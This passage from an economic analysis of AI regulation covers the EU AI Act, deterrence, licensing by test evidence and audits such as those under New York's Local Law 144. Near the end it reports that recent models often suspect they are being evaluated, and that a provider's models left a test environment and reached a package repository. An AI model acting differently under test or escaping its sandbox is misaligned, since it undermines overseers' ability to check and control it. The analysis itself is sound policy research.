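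Companies can influence real rules by lobbying while legislators write them. Kotowski and colleagues' model excludes this by assuming there is no political pressure, but Ebers's account of how France and Germany pressed for a high compute threshold suggests that such pressure mattered for the AI Act. A rule moves the opportunity for influence to an earlier stage, where outsiders may see it more easily but only well-organised groups take part.

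Kotowski and colleagues also suggest combining the two, with a rule that first excludes the worst option and a standard that later settles the rest. For image generators, the rule might require every developer to check its training data against existing lists of known child abuse images. The "reasonable and adequate" standard would still govern everything beyond that minimum.

### A compute threshold ages

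The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a rule that is cheap for lawmakers to write and for companies to apply. In Kaplow's model, most of the expense of a rule comes from working out what its content should be. Legislators can avoid that expense by choosing a number without knowing much about how it relates to danger, but the rule is then over- and under-inclusive, covering some safe models and missing some dangerous ones.

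Over time, a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models and catches a growing number of unremarkable ones. If developers halve the compute needed to reach a given capability each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 has an equally capable successor in 2026 that takes 2.5 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, and more companies cross the threshold with models that are far behind the best. Moving the threshold can't correct both errors at once, since a lower one would catch more unremarkable models and a higher one would miss more of the small, capable ones.

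A threshold can also start out too high to matter. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an American executive order whose reporting duties covered only systems more advanced than any that then existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. These provisions make the rule fit its purpose better but make it less predictable. Korobkin describes how a rule with enough unpredictable exceptions turns into a standard, and this would happen if the Commission designated many small models one by one. Developers could then no longer tell from their own records whether the extra duties applied.

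The threshold is defensible for now because crossing it leads to more testing and reporting, which need not stop anyone from building a harmless model. It would be a much worse basis for a ban on training, because every model it wrongly covered would be a useful one that nobody could build.

### The harmonised standards that came late

The duties for high-risk systems are mostly standards rather than rules, with words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". Harmonised technical standards were supposed to supply much of the detail before the duties applied. These are voluntary, which avoids some over-inclusion, because a provider whose unusual product fits them badly can show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

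The documents weren't ready in time. The European Parliament and Council explain that this, together with delays in setting up national authorities and systems for checking products, had made compliance more burdensome than expected, so they postponed the duties to avoid a significant increase in costs. In Kaplow's terms, companies would have had to apply the bare standard at €10,000 a time while they waited for a version that cost €1,000 to apply. Delays in setting up authorities would have been a problem under any kind of law, so the postponement only partly supports his theory.

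The simple break-even leaves out the harm caused by postponing the high-risk duties until the law is clearer. The CV ranker that wrongly rejects about 20 people a year because of a disability will reject about 27 during the 16 months of postponement. Only the rejections that the duties would have prevented count as harm from the delay, and there are fewer than 27 of those.

The deepfake ban, by contrast, already applies, although no harmonised standard specifies which filters are adequate. Companies that make image generators have to interpret the law themselves, as makers of CV rankers would have had to without the postponement. Legislators evidently thought that stopping deepfakes was urgent enough to justify the uncertainty.

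To avoid another delay, they told the Commission to have guidance, harmonised standards and other support ready in time for the new dates. A deadline doesn't guarantee that anyone knows enough to write good guidance, and rushed guidance could leave companies with a clear rule that serves its purpose badly.

### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues propose writing the law in stages for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones available. Regulators would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make these systems safe and secure. These principles are close to what Kaplow calls standards. Regulators would add specific rules as they learned more, though some requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and independent third parties would have to monitor closely how developers followed the principles, and governments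 would urgently have to build their own expertise.

The model of private costs supports this order. In Kotowski and colleagues' example, the standard's average gain falls from €760,000 to €460,000 per company when the regulator starts with a better estimate of how many companies have low costs. Waiting to see what companies do is less useful when the regulator already knows more, so the case for a rule gets stronger as the regulator learns.

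But if developers know that regulators will later turn current practices into rules, they have a reason to avoid expensive practices now. Schuett and colleagues want close supervision because they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have little expertise and limited access to information, but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. That may well be true, just as a doctor can often recognise poor treatment without being able to write a textbook. But the regulator still needs to see what the company is doing.

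Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, and they accept that more rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. A company that spends billions on computing can afford lawyers, but a vendor of CV-ranking software may not be able to. The assumption therefore seems wrong for most of the companies that the AI Act's high-risk duties will cover.

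### Leashes and guardrails

Supporters of management-based regulation doubt that regulators should ultimately aim for specific rules. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) distinguishes several methods of regulation. In the case of the CV ranker, a prescriptive law might order the provider to ignore gaps in employment. A performance-based law might limit wrongful rejections to one in 10,000 and let the provider decide how to meet that limit. A management-based law would require the provider to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it, with penalties for having no plan or breaking it. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) finds that nearly all Western AI regulation up to that point was management-based. Article 9 of the AI Act and California's SB 53 largely fit this description.

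Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that management-based regulation suits AI better than prescriptive rules do. They compare prescriptive rules to guardrails, which are fixed beside a known road, and management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore while keeping it under control. Coglianese (2024), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI needs management-based regulation because it is extremely varied. This is a serious reply to Schuett and colleagues, because learning more about what works doesn't make a chatbot, a CV ranker and a medical scanner any more alike.

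The reply is more convincing for AI in general than for a single narrow problem. Image generators differ too, but they could all run the same check for known child abuse images, and letting each company devise its own plan for that would achieve little. Schuett and colleagues also expect the right degree of detail to vary between requirements, so the two sides may disagree less about any particular duty than it seems from their slogans.

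Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that their "leash" approach demands human oversight. An inspector can check from a company's records whether it wrote a plan and followed it, so that part of the duty is almost as easy to enforce as a rule. To judge whether the plan was any good, the inspector has to apply a standard, which requires knowing how the model behaves.

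## Incentives when behaviour is only partly observable

A company that expects inspectors to miss most of what its model does may conclude that breaking the law is worth the risk. The economist Gary Becker analysed this kind of calculation in 1968. In its simplest form, a fine deters a breach only if the probability of paying it (p), multiplied by its size (F), exceeds the gain from the breach (G):

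p × F > G

Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion has a 2 per cent chance of being fined for a prohibited practice. Its maximum fine is €700 million, so the expected fine is at most €14 million and deters only breaches that would earn less than that. Deterring a breach worth €100 million would require the chance of a fine to be more than one in seven.

A start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces a maximum fine of €140,000 and an expected fine of €2,800. The expected fine is 0.14 per cent of turnover for both companies, but a prohibited practice may be a sideline for the large company and the start-up's entire business. If the start-up makes €500,000 a year from a nudify app, it still profits even if it is certain to pay the maximum once a year. Deterring it requires something other than a fine, such as an order to withdraw the app or a criminal prosecution of its owners.

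If an authority inspects a fifth of companies, an inspection finds a quarter of breaches, and the authority can prove 40 per cent of what it finds, a breach has a 2 per cent chance of being proved. Doubling any of the three rates doubles the expected fine, so better tests can deter as much as more inspections. Heyes (1994) makes a related point about pollution: inspections can miss breaches, and the polluter's own technology probably affects how often they do. An AI company likewise influences its chance of getting caught when it decides which logs to keep.

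### Relabelling and staying away from the line

A ban gives companies a reason to describe a forbidden product as something else. The vendor of the interview software might stop advertising enthusiasm detection and instead offer a "communication score" based on pauses and tone of voice. Suppose this lowers a large vendor's chance of paying the maximum fine from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Its expected fine falls from €140 million to €14 million, so a product that earns €50 million becomes worth selling.

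Doubling the fine wouldn't solve this. The expected fine for the relabelled product would rise to only €28 million, still less than the product earns. The new label would save the vendor €252 million in expected fines instead of €126 million, making it worth spending more on disguise. Authorities can respond by testing what a product does, which costs more than reading its advertisements. The employer is also liable, whatever the vendor calls the software, but may know less than the vendor about how the score works.

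Companies that obey the law may also avoid lawful products that resemble banned ones. Suppose the €10 billion company could earn €5 million from an alarm that detects stress in lorry drivers' voices. The ban exempts safety uses, but if there is a 1 per cent chance that an authority will decide the alarm is not a safety use and impose the maximum fine, the expected cost is €7 million and the company drops the alarm. The start-up's expected cost would be €1,400. Products that resemble banned ones may therefore be left to firms that face only small fines. An authority can reduce this problem by setting fines for honest mistakes far below the maximum. At a tenth of the maximum, the large company's expected cost would be €700,000, and it would keep the alarm.

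### Vague standards

Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that vague legal standards can make companies either too careful or not careful enough. A company that falls short of a vague standard may escape liability, which weakens its reason to comply. But each extra precaution reduces its chance of being found liable, which gives it a reason to do more than the law requires. Which effect is stronger depends on how uncertain the standard is.

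Suppose legislators want image generators to have good safeguards. Basic safeguards cost nothing extra, good ones cost €4 million, and very good ones cost €7 million. The fine is €20 million, and for now the authority examines every company. The table gives the chance of a fine, followed by the company's total expected cost.

| Safeguards | Clear standard | Somewhat vague | Very vague |
|---|---|---|---|
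| Basic | 100%, €20m | 95%, €19m | 60%, €12m |
| Good | 0%, €4m | 30%, €10m | 50%, €14m |
| Very good | 0%, €7m | 5%, €8m | 45%, €16m |

Under the clear standard, the company chooses good safeguards. When the standard is somewhat vague, it pays for very good ones, because spending an extra €3 million reduces its expected fine by €5 million. When the standard is very vague, precautions make so little difference to the outcome that the company does the minimum.

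If the authority examines only one company in ten, all expected fines fall by 90 per cent and basic safeguards are the cheapest choice in every column, however clearly the rules are worded.

Vagueness also affects a company's profits. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that legal uncertainty makes risk-neutral firms worse off if larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement, or if they lead to higher sanctions. Suppose each point by which a company falls short of a legal standard adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a sanction and €1 million to its size. A company that knows it is two points short expects to pay €400,000. If it is equally likely to be one point short or three, it expects to pay €500,000, because being three points short raises the expected sanction by more than being one point short lowers it.

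The same article finds that firms benefit from legal uncertainty if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans. This is probably because such a firm loses little from a refusal, while a favourable interpretation lets it go ahead.

### The incentive not to test

Some duties begin only when a provider knows about a problem. This gives providers a reason not to look for problems, although the condition seems fair because nobody can fix a flaw they haven't found. In risk hacking, a provider runs few tests so that it can report a low risk, but under a duty triggered by knowledge, it may do best to run none.

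Suppose a test of an image generator costs €100,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a serious flaw that costs €5 million to fix. The provider expects to spend €1.6 million if it tests and fixes whatever it finds. If the law punishes only flaws the provider knew about, not testing costs it nothing. The test results would also be evidence against the provider if it found a flaw and repaired it too slowly.

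Legislators can extend the duty to flaws the provider should have known about. If the fine is €35 million, a provider that doesn't test then faces an expected penalty of €10.5 million multiplied by the chance that the authority discovers the flaw. Testing is cheaper only if that chance is above about 15 per cent, so the provider's incentive to test still depends on detection.

The AI Act uses both side-constraints and risk-weighted rules. The provider of a high-risk system must look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks as well as known ones, so ignorance is not a complete defence. The deepfake ban requires the provider to have safeguards in advance and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A company that gives people no convenient way to report misuse will receive fewer reports. An authority could require a reporting channel, choose some of the tests itself, and impose lower fines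 on companies that find and disclose their own flaws.

### When nobody can measure what matters

These distortions don't show that a ban is worse than a conditional duty, because conditions also fail when an authority can't measure what they are meant to protect. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. If a worker has two tasks and an employer can measure only one, strong rewards for that task draw effort away from the other. A teacher paid by pupils' test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Sometimes the employer does better by paying a fixed salary or forbidding activities that compete for the worker's time.

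Suppose the law allowed emotion recognition in job interviews if it was accurate enough. An authority could measure accuracy much more easily than how far the software intimidated applicants or exposed feelings they wanted to keep private. If the vendor put all its engineers to work on accuracy, the software might bring €10 million in benefits and do €15 million of harm that no test could find. If half worked on protecting applicants, the benefits might be €7 million and the harm €3 million. The second arrangement would be best, but the law can't secure it because nobody can verify the protection. A ban would bring neither benefits nor harm, so it would be €5 million better than the first arrangement.

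The equivalent of a fixed salary wouldn't help much here. The authority could stop rewarding accuracy, but customers would still pay for it.

This is a strong argument for a ban if the unmeasured harm is probably large. But it doesn't establish how large the harm is, and legislators have to judge that because nobody can measure it. If the harm in the first arrangement were €4 million, the ban would reduce net benefit by €6 million.

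### When a breach is easier to find than the harm

A ban can also be cheaper to enforce. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) compares limits on an activity with taxes on it. If a town forbids shops to sell alcohol on Sundays, any passer-by can see an open shop and complain. If it taxes Sunday sales instead, an inspector has to check the accounts for Sunday sales recorded as Saturday sales.

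In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, an enforcer brings a case only if the reward is greater than the cost. Suppose a conviction is worth €10,000 to an inspector's career, a court case costs her €6,000, and uncovering an unpaid tax costs another €7,000. She will enforce a ban, which costs her €6,000, but not a tax, which costs her €13,000. If she enforced the tax, it would be the better policy, because only businesses whose benefits exceed their harm would operate. Without enforcement, all the businesses operate. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that this is worse than having none operate, so the ban is the better policy.

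Raising the inspector's reward above €13,000 would make the tax enforceable, but it might also tempt her to bring unfounded cases. Bans can be evaded too. When Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, they kept borrowing through elaborate swap contracts, in effect relabelling the loans.

The argument applies better to some of the AI Act's bans than to others. Anyone can find an app that advertises undressing people, and a competitor or a journalist can report it. But a job applicant can't tell whether interview software infers her emotions unless the vendor advertises the feature or an employee reveals it. The ban on manipulation requires so much proof that it has hardly any of the cost advantage Glaeser and Shleifer describe.

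The law can also save money by waiting for harm. Under the negligence rule, a court examines a company's precautions only after somebody has been hurt. Shavell (2013), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, shows in a simple model that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce than regulation that checks compliance whether or not there has been harm. Because courts examine fewer companies, each examination should often be more detailed. Inspecting 1,000 providers at €50,000 each would cost €50 million. If only 20 of them caused harm, courts could spend €500,000 on each case for a total of €10 million.

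Negligence liability deters AI harms only if victims notice the harm and can trace it to a provider. A woman who finds a deepfake of herself knows that someone has wronged her, but she may not know which generator made it. If a CV ranker rejects an applicant because of a disability, the applicant may never suspect it. Liability also deters too little if the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Shavell's argument is therefore strongest for harm that is visible, traceable and moderate in size. For hidden harm, an authority has to investigate before anyone complains.

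### Licences that depend on evidence

An authority could also make providers prove that they comply. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study when this can work if the authority can test a model's outputs but not look inside it. They want every provider that meets a requirement to enter the market and every provider that breaks it to stay out.

An ordinary pass mark may not keep out providers of bad models. Suppose market access is worth €50 million, the entry fee is €1 million, and the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad models. A provider with a bad model can expect €2.5 million in return for the €1 million fee, so it applies. The error rate has to be 2 per cent or less to deter it. But a stricter test also fails more good models. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, with a fee worth 15 per cent of the market, a very strict test kept out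 compliant providers too.

They therefore let the authority offer a menu of licences, each of which limits what a provider may earn depending on its test results. Suppose the requirement is an average error rate below 8 per cent. The licence costs €920,000 and lets the provider earn €1 million if its model answers a randomly chosen question correctly, and nothing otherwise. A provider with a 5 per cent error rate expects to earn €950,000, so it buys the licence, while one with a 9 per cent error rate expects to earn €910,000 and does not. The authority doesn't need to know either error rate, because each provider decides using what it knows about its own model.

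Singh and colleagues prove that some menu can sort all providers correctly if and only if the evidence distributions of the non-compliant providers form a closed and convex set. A provider's evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result. A set is convex if mixing any two of its members gives another member, and closed if it contains every distribution that its members get arbitrarily close to.

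1. Suppose that two providers expect no more than the fee from any licence. A provider that randomly alternates between their models expects the average of what they expect, which is also no more than the fee. Any menu that keeps out the first two therefore keeps out the mixture, so the set of excluded distributions is always convex.
2. If a series of excluded distributions approaches a limit, the expected earnings approach a limit too. Numbers that never exceed the fee can't approach one that does, so the menu also excludes the limiting distribution. The excluded set is therefore always closed, and a menu can be exactly right only if the non-compliant set is closed and convex as well.
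3. Conversely, suppose that the non-compliant set has both properties. A theorem in geometry, the Hahn-Banach theorem, then guarantees that for each compliant provider there is some way of scoring test results that gives it a higher expected score than any non-compliant provider. The authority can rescale the scores into earnings so that non-compliant providers expect at most the fee and the compliant one expects more. The menu consists of one such licence for every compliant provider.

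### Two failing models that pass together

Suppose a law limits a CV ranker's error rate to 10 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women. One model makes errors for 2 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that chooses between them at random for each applicant has an error rate of 9 per cent for each group, and passes.

The non-compliant set isn't convex here, because a mixture of two failing models can pass. Suppose a licence of the kind described above attracts an honest provider whose single model has a 9 per cent error rate for each group. That provider produces the same evidence as the mixture, so its expected earnings are the average of what providers using each of the two failing models would earn. If that average is above the fee, at least one of those providers must also expect to earn more than the fee, so any such licence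 that attracts the honest provider also attracts one with a failing model.

A limit of 8 per cent on the average error rate doesn't have this problem. If the groups are equally large, both models average 9 per cent, and so does any mixture of them. But a limit on the average protects people less well. A model that is wrong about 1 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women passes with an average of 7.5 per cent, although the original limit was meant to protect women.

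If the authority kept the separate limits and also excluded every mixture of failing models, it could admit only models whose two error rates, in this example, add up to less than 10 per cent. It would have to reject an honest model with a 6 per cent error rate for each group.

Whether alternating between models is cheating depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators want men and women to face the same low risk of error, alternating achieves that. If they object to using a model that treats women much worse than men, they should require each model to pass separately, and an authority would need access to the provider's systems to check. Singh and colleagues also warn that requirements an authority could enforce one by one may be impossible to enforce together, because a provider that fails any of them is non-compliant. The AI Act's duties on accuracy, robustness and bias could create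 this problem if harmonised standards turn each into a separate numerical limit.

### "Never" and "almost never"

The theorem also applies to a law that forbids an image generator from ever producing a sexual deepfake. (This example is not from Singh and colleagues.) A generator breaks this law if its failure rate is above zero. The set of generators that break it is convex, since mixing two generators that sometimes fail gives another that sometimes fails. But the set isn't closed. It contains generators with failure rates of one in a thousand, one in a million, one in a billion and so on, and these approach a generator that never fails, which is outside the set.

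No menu of licences can therefore admit the perfect generator and exclude all others. Suppose a licence costs €1 million and lets a provider earn €1.01 million if its generator passes 3,000 tests without a failure. A provider with a perfect generator makes €10,000 profit. A provider whose generator fails once in a million requests passes 99.7 per cent of the time and expects about €7,000 profit, so it also enters. Running more tests or raising the fee would keep this provider out, but one with a low enough failure rate would still enter.

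A positive tolerance removes the difficulty. If a generator is non-compliant when it fails in at least one attempt in 100,000, the non-compliant set is closed, because failure rates at or above that level can't converge to a rate below it. The set is also convex, so a suitable menu exists. However, a provider whose generator is just within the limit may need a very large number of tests to prove that it complies.

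This argument concerns what an authority can establish by sampling outputs, so it doesn't show that the law should tolerate deepfakes. Legislators can still ban outright conduct that leaves records, such as scraping faces. For a general generator's outputs, the phrase "reliably prevent" in the AI Act already leaves room for a tolerated failure rate.

### What the theorem leaves out

The result about mixtures depends on how a licence uses the evidence. In the theorem, the licence's expected value for a mixture is the average of its values for the parts. If an authority could base a licence on thousands of independent test cases, it could estimate the error rates for men and women separately, and distinguish a steady 9 per cent for each from 2 per cent for one and 16 per cent for the other. It still couldn't tell whether the 9 per cent came from one model or two. The result about "never" is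 more robust, since for any fixed number of tests, a generator with a low enough failure rate is almost as likely to pass as a perfect one.

Singh and colleagues also assume that providers know their own evidence distributions and maximise expected profit. The first assumption is doubtful for large models. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training an AI system to writing a contract that can't cover every situation, and conclude that nobody can be sure what the system is optimising. A provider that overestimates its model will enter when it should stay out, and a cautious provider with a good model may stay out when it should enter. The guarantees also cover only decisions made before testing, so the mechanism doesn't stop a bad provider that enters anyway and gets lucky in testing.

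The theorem treats each provider separately, so it also leaves out competition and collusion. It assumes that tests resemble real use, an assumption that fails if a provider trains its model to do well on the tests. Singh and colleagues add that the cost of proving compliance could strengthen large companies, and that an authority can choose the wrong requirement and enforce it perfectly.

The experiments are small but informative. In one, ordinary training taught a model to recognise waterbirds partly by the water in the background, while another model learned to rely on the background less. The second model's licence rose to the maximum of 250, against a fee of 15, and the first model couldn't earn back its fee. The authority knew which bad model to guard against, which made its task easier. In another experiment, the authority allowed a gap of less than 0.6 between the rates at which two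 groups received a favourable prediction. Because it estimated the gap imperfectly, some providers with a gap of 0.5 stayed out although they complied.

### Choosing what to audit

An authority can examine only part of a model's behaviour, so it matters which part it chooses. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) model a regulator that sees only a simple description of a lender's credit-scoring model, based on a few variables. The regulator can either allow only models simple enough to understand fully, or allow complex models and restrict what the simple description may show.

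They tested these options on American credit records, using a scoring model with more than 500 variables, trained on over 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the audit used the variables that best summarised the model's average behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When it used the variables most closely connected with differences between the groups, the gap almost disappeared. Requiring a simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

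This is good evidence against banning complex models just because nobody can fully explain them. The targeted audit worked because the regulator knew what it was looking for, and differences in approval rates are fairly easy to define. Blattner and colleagues accept that a simple model can be the better choice if the company's aims differ greatly from the regulator's, or if the audit can't easily detect the difference. An authority auditing a CV ranker can look for variables connected with disability, but it may not know which harmful behaviour to look for in a general-purpose model.

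### When higher fines achieve little

Companies and auditors also respond to each other. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people ask a company to remove their data from a trained model. Deleting the data from a database isn't enough, because the model has already learned from it. The company can reduce the data's influence without retraining the whole model, but more thorough removal makes the model less accurate. An auditor can check the result only with statistical tests.

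In the main version of their model, the chance of catching incomplete removal is:

1 − e^(−mε)

Here m is the number of tests, and ε measures how much influence the data may still have. With four tests, the auditor catches a careless company (ε = 0.5) 86 per cent of the time and a more careful one (ε = 0.1) only 33 per cent of the time. To catch the careful company as often as the careless one, the auditor would need 20 tests.

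Raising the fine makes the company remove data more thoroughly, but with diminishing effect. In the simulations, the effect levelled off once the fine was about twice the cost of a single test. Lin and colleagues call excessive penalties counterproductive because they impose costs on society without a proportionate gain in compliance, although in their results a higher fine never reduces compliance. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* comes closer to showing that high fines can backfire. In its model, companies decide how much care to take and enforcers decide how hard to look for violations. The highest possible fine may then reduce overall welfare if the legal standard is already set optimally.

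Lin and colleagues also find that more requests for removal don't always require more tests. Complying with many requests damages the model more, so the company removes each person's data less thoroughly, which is easier to detect. When the fine and the number of requests are both high, the auditor can save money by testing less. This is efficient for an auditor that counts fines as income, but the people who asked for removal have their data removed less thoroughly.

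The same reservation applies to their result on transparency. The auditor always does better overall by announcing the number of tests in advance, because it can then commit to a number that accounts for the company's reaction. But if it cares enough about fines and costs compared with compliance, it announces fewer tests than it would have run without an announcement, and the company removes less data.

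The Cato Institute (2022) describes an experiment in which government agents penalised market vendors for selling illegal fish. Researchers varied how often and how predictably the agents came, and used mystery shoppers to see how the vendors reacted. The results supported random visits. An AI authority could similarly announce how many audits it will carry out each year but keep the dates and test questions secret.

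## What inspection and compliance have looked like in practice

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose AI model, test the model and fine its provider. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. The Act sets the same maximum for withholding documents as for breaking the underlying duty, so a provider can't lower the maximum fine it faces by withholding a damaging document.

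### What the Commission can see

The AI Office has to use these powers roughly in order. It usually starts by asking for documents and information, so at first it mostly learns about a model from what the provider chose to write down. It may evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. To do so, it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

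The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Radiocor's *AI*, an Italian news agency report, puts the number of companies at about thirty. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Office asked how providers protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release.

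The AI Office has few people to read the replies. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives the official count as more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in late July. If 40 specialists were split equally among thirty providers, each provider would get little more than one, and some providers release several models a year. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Office is adding 38 people. The Office's budget has also been modest. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares its €46.5 million with the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with, although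 the UK institute has no power to issue fines.

The Office can also interview a company's staff, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These may be its most useful powers, because employees can reveal things that sampling can't, such as a test the company skipped or a result it left out of the file.

### Testing from outside

Many audits of AI systems are "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sends the model inputs and examines the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues for giving auditors more access. With "white-box" access, an auditor can examine the model's parameters and internal activity, search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it to find out what it is capable of. The paper also argues that auditors should see how the company built and tested the model, because knowing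 what was in the training data, for example, helps them decide where to look for problems.

Companies worry that giving auditors wider access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work on the company's premises or through an interface that permits certain analyses without revealing the parameters. The AI Act's provision on source code gives the Commission a legal basis to request more than black-box access. How much the Commission learns will depend on how well its staff can interpret what they see, because a model's parameters don't explain its behaviour.

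*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification meant to withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. The levels are useful because "independently audited" can otherwise mean almost anything. But the higher levels need a lot of expert labour, which regulators lack.

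Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes it harder to infer ordinary behaviour from test results. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment evaluation.

### 391 employers in New York

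Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has forbidden employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The audit reports an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with Local Law 144 even if the audit shows a large disparity.

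A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at the score and also read the CVs can easily decide that the tool isn't covered. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over this question as "unfettered".

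Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024). During the law's first half-year, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for what an applicant should be able to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). An employer that posted nothing might have been breaking the law, might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that its tool was outside the definition. Outsiders could not tell which, a condition Wright and colleagues named "null compliance".

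Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. But an employer whose audit produces a ratio of 0.6 can tell its recruiters to give the tool's score less weight, conclude that the law no longer applies, and publish nothing. If employers did this, the public would see mostly good results even if many tools were biased.

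The auditors also had a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left them to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing firm, studied audits conducted under the law and list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the problems. Two honest audits of the same tool could therefore reach different ratios.

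In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The comptroller also reported that three quarters of test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the right department.

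The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so 250 working days could cost an employer up to $374,000. Detection was the weak point, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about and the department's own reviews missed most suspected breaches. The auditors found 17 times as many as the department did with the same number of inspections.

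### Self-classification under the AI Act

Providers that claim the exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act will have to register, which gives authorities a list of companies to check. But a provider that decides its product was never on the list of high-risk uses won't appear in the register, and null compliance could recur among such providers.

Since these duties don't apply until December 2027, there is no record of how companies classify their systems when the duties bind them. The best early indication comes from the appliedAI Institute in Germany, which tried in 2023 to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It found 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and couldn't classify the remaining 40 per cent. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, depending on who classifies the unclear systems. The Commission had expected 5 to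 15 per cent. The final text and the Commission's draft guidelines have probably settled some of the unclear cases, but vendors, unlike the institute, gain from a low-risk classification.

There is one case that bears on how providers apply a duty to report on themselves. Soares writes that, by the Commission's own admission, OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May 2026, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. It isn't clear whether OpenAI judged the incident too minor to report or neglected the duty. A single case can't show how often providers fail to report.

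### Precise and vague instructions in the laboratory

None of this shows what New York's employers would have done under a more precise definition. Experiments can vary the wording and keep everything else the same. When a norm is ambiguous, people may interpret it in whatever way suits them or follow what others around them consider acceptable. Feldman and Harel (2008) examined these two influences together in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, an experimental study of the choice between rules and standards.

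Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, asked people to edit a document. Some received detailed instructions and others general ones. The experiment also varied whether the instructions appealed to good faith and whether anyone would review the work, which gave eight combinations. Participants could do more than the instructions required, so the researchers could measure compliance and quality separately.

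Boussalis and colleagues found that people performed better with detailed instructions than with vague ones. They had expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to increase compliance but worsen performance. They link the improvement to the kind of task, since editors need to know what to correct. An engineer who has never seen a risk file and has to write one for a CV ranker is in a similar position, so a detailed harmonised standard helps her as well as constraining her.

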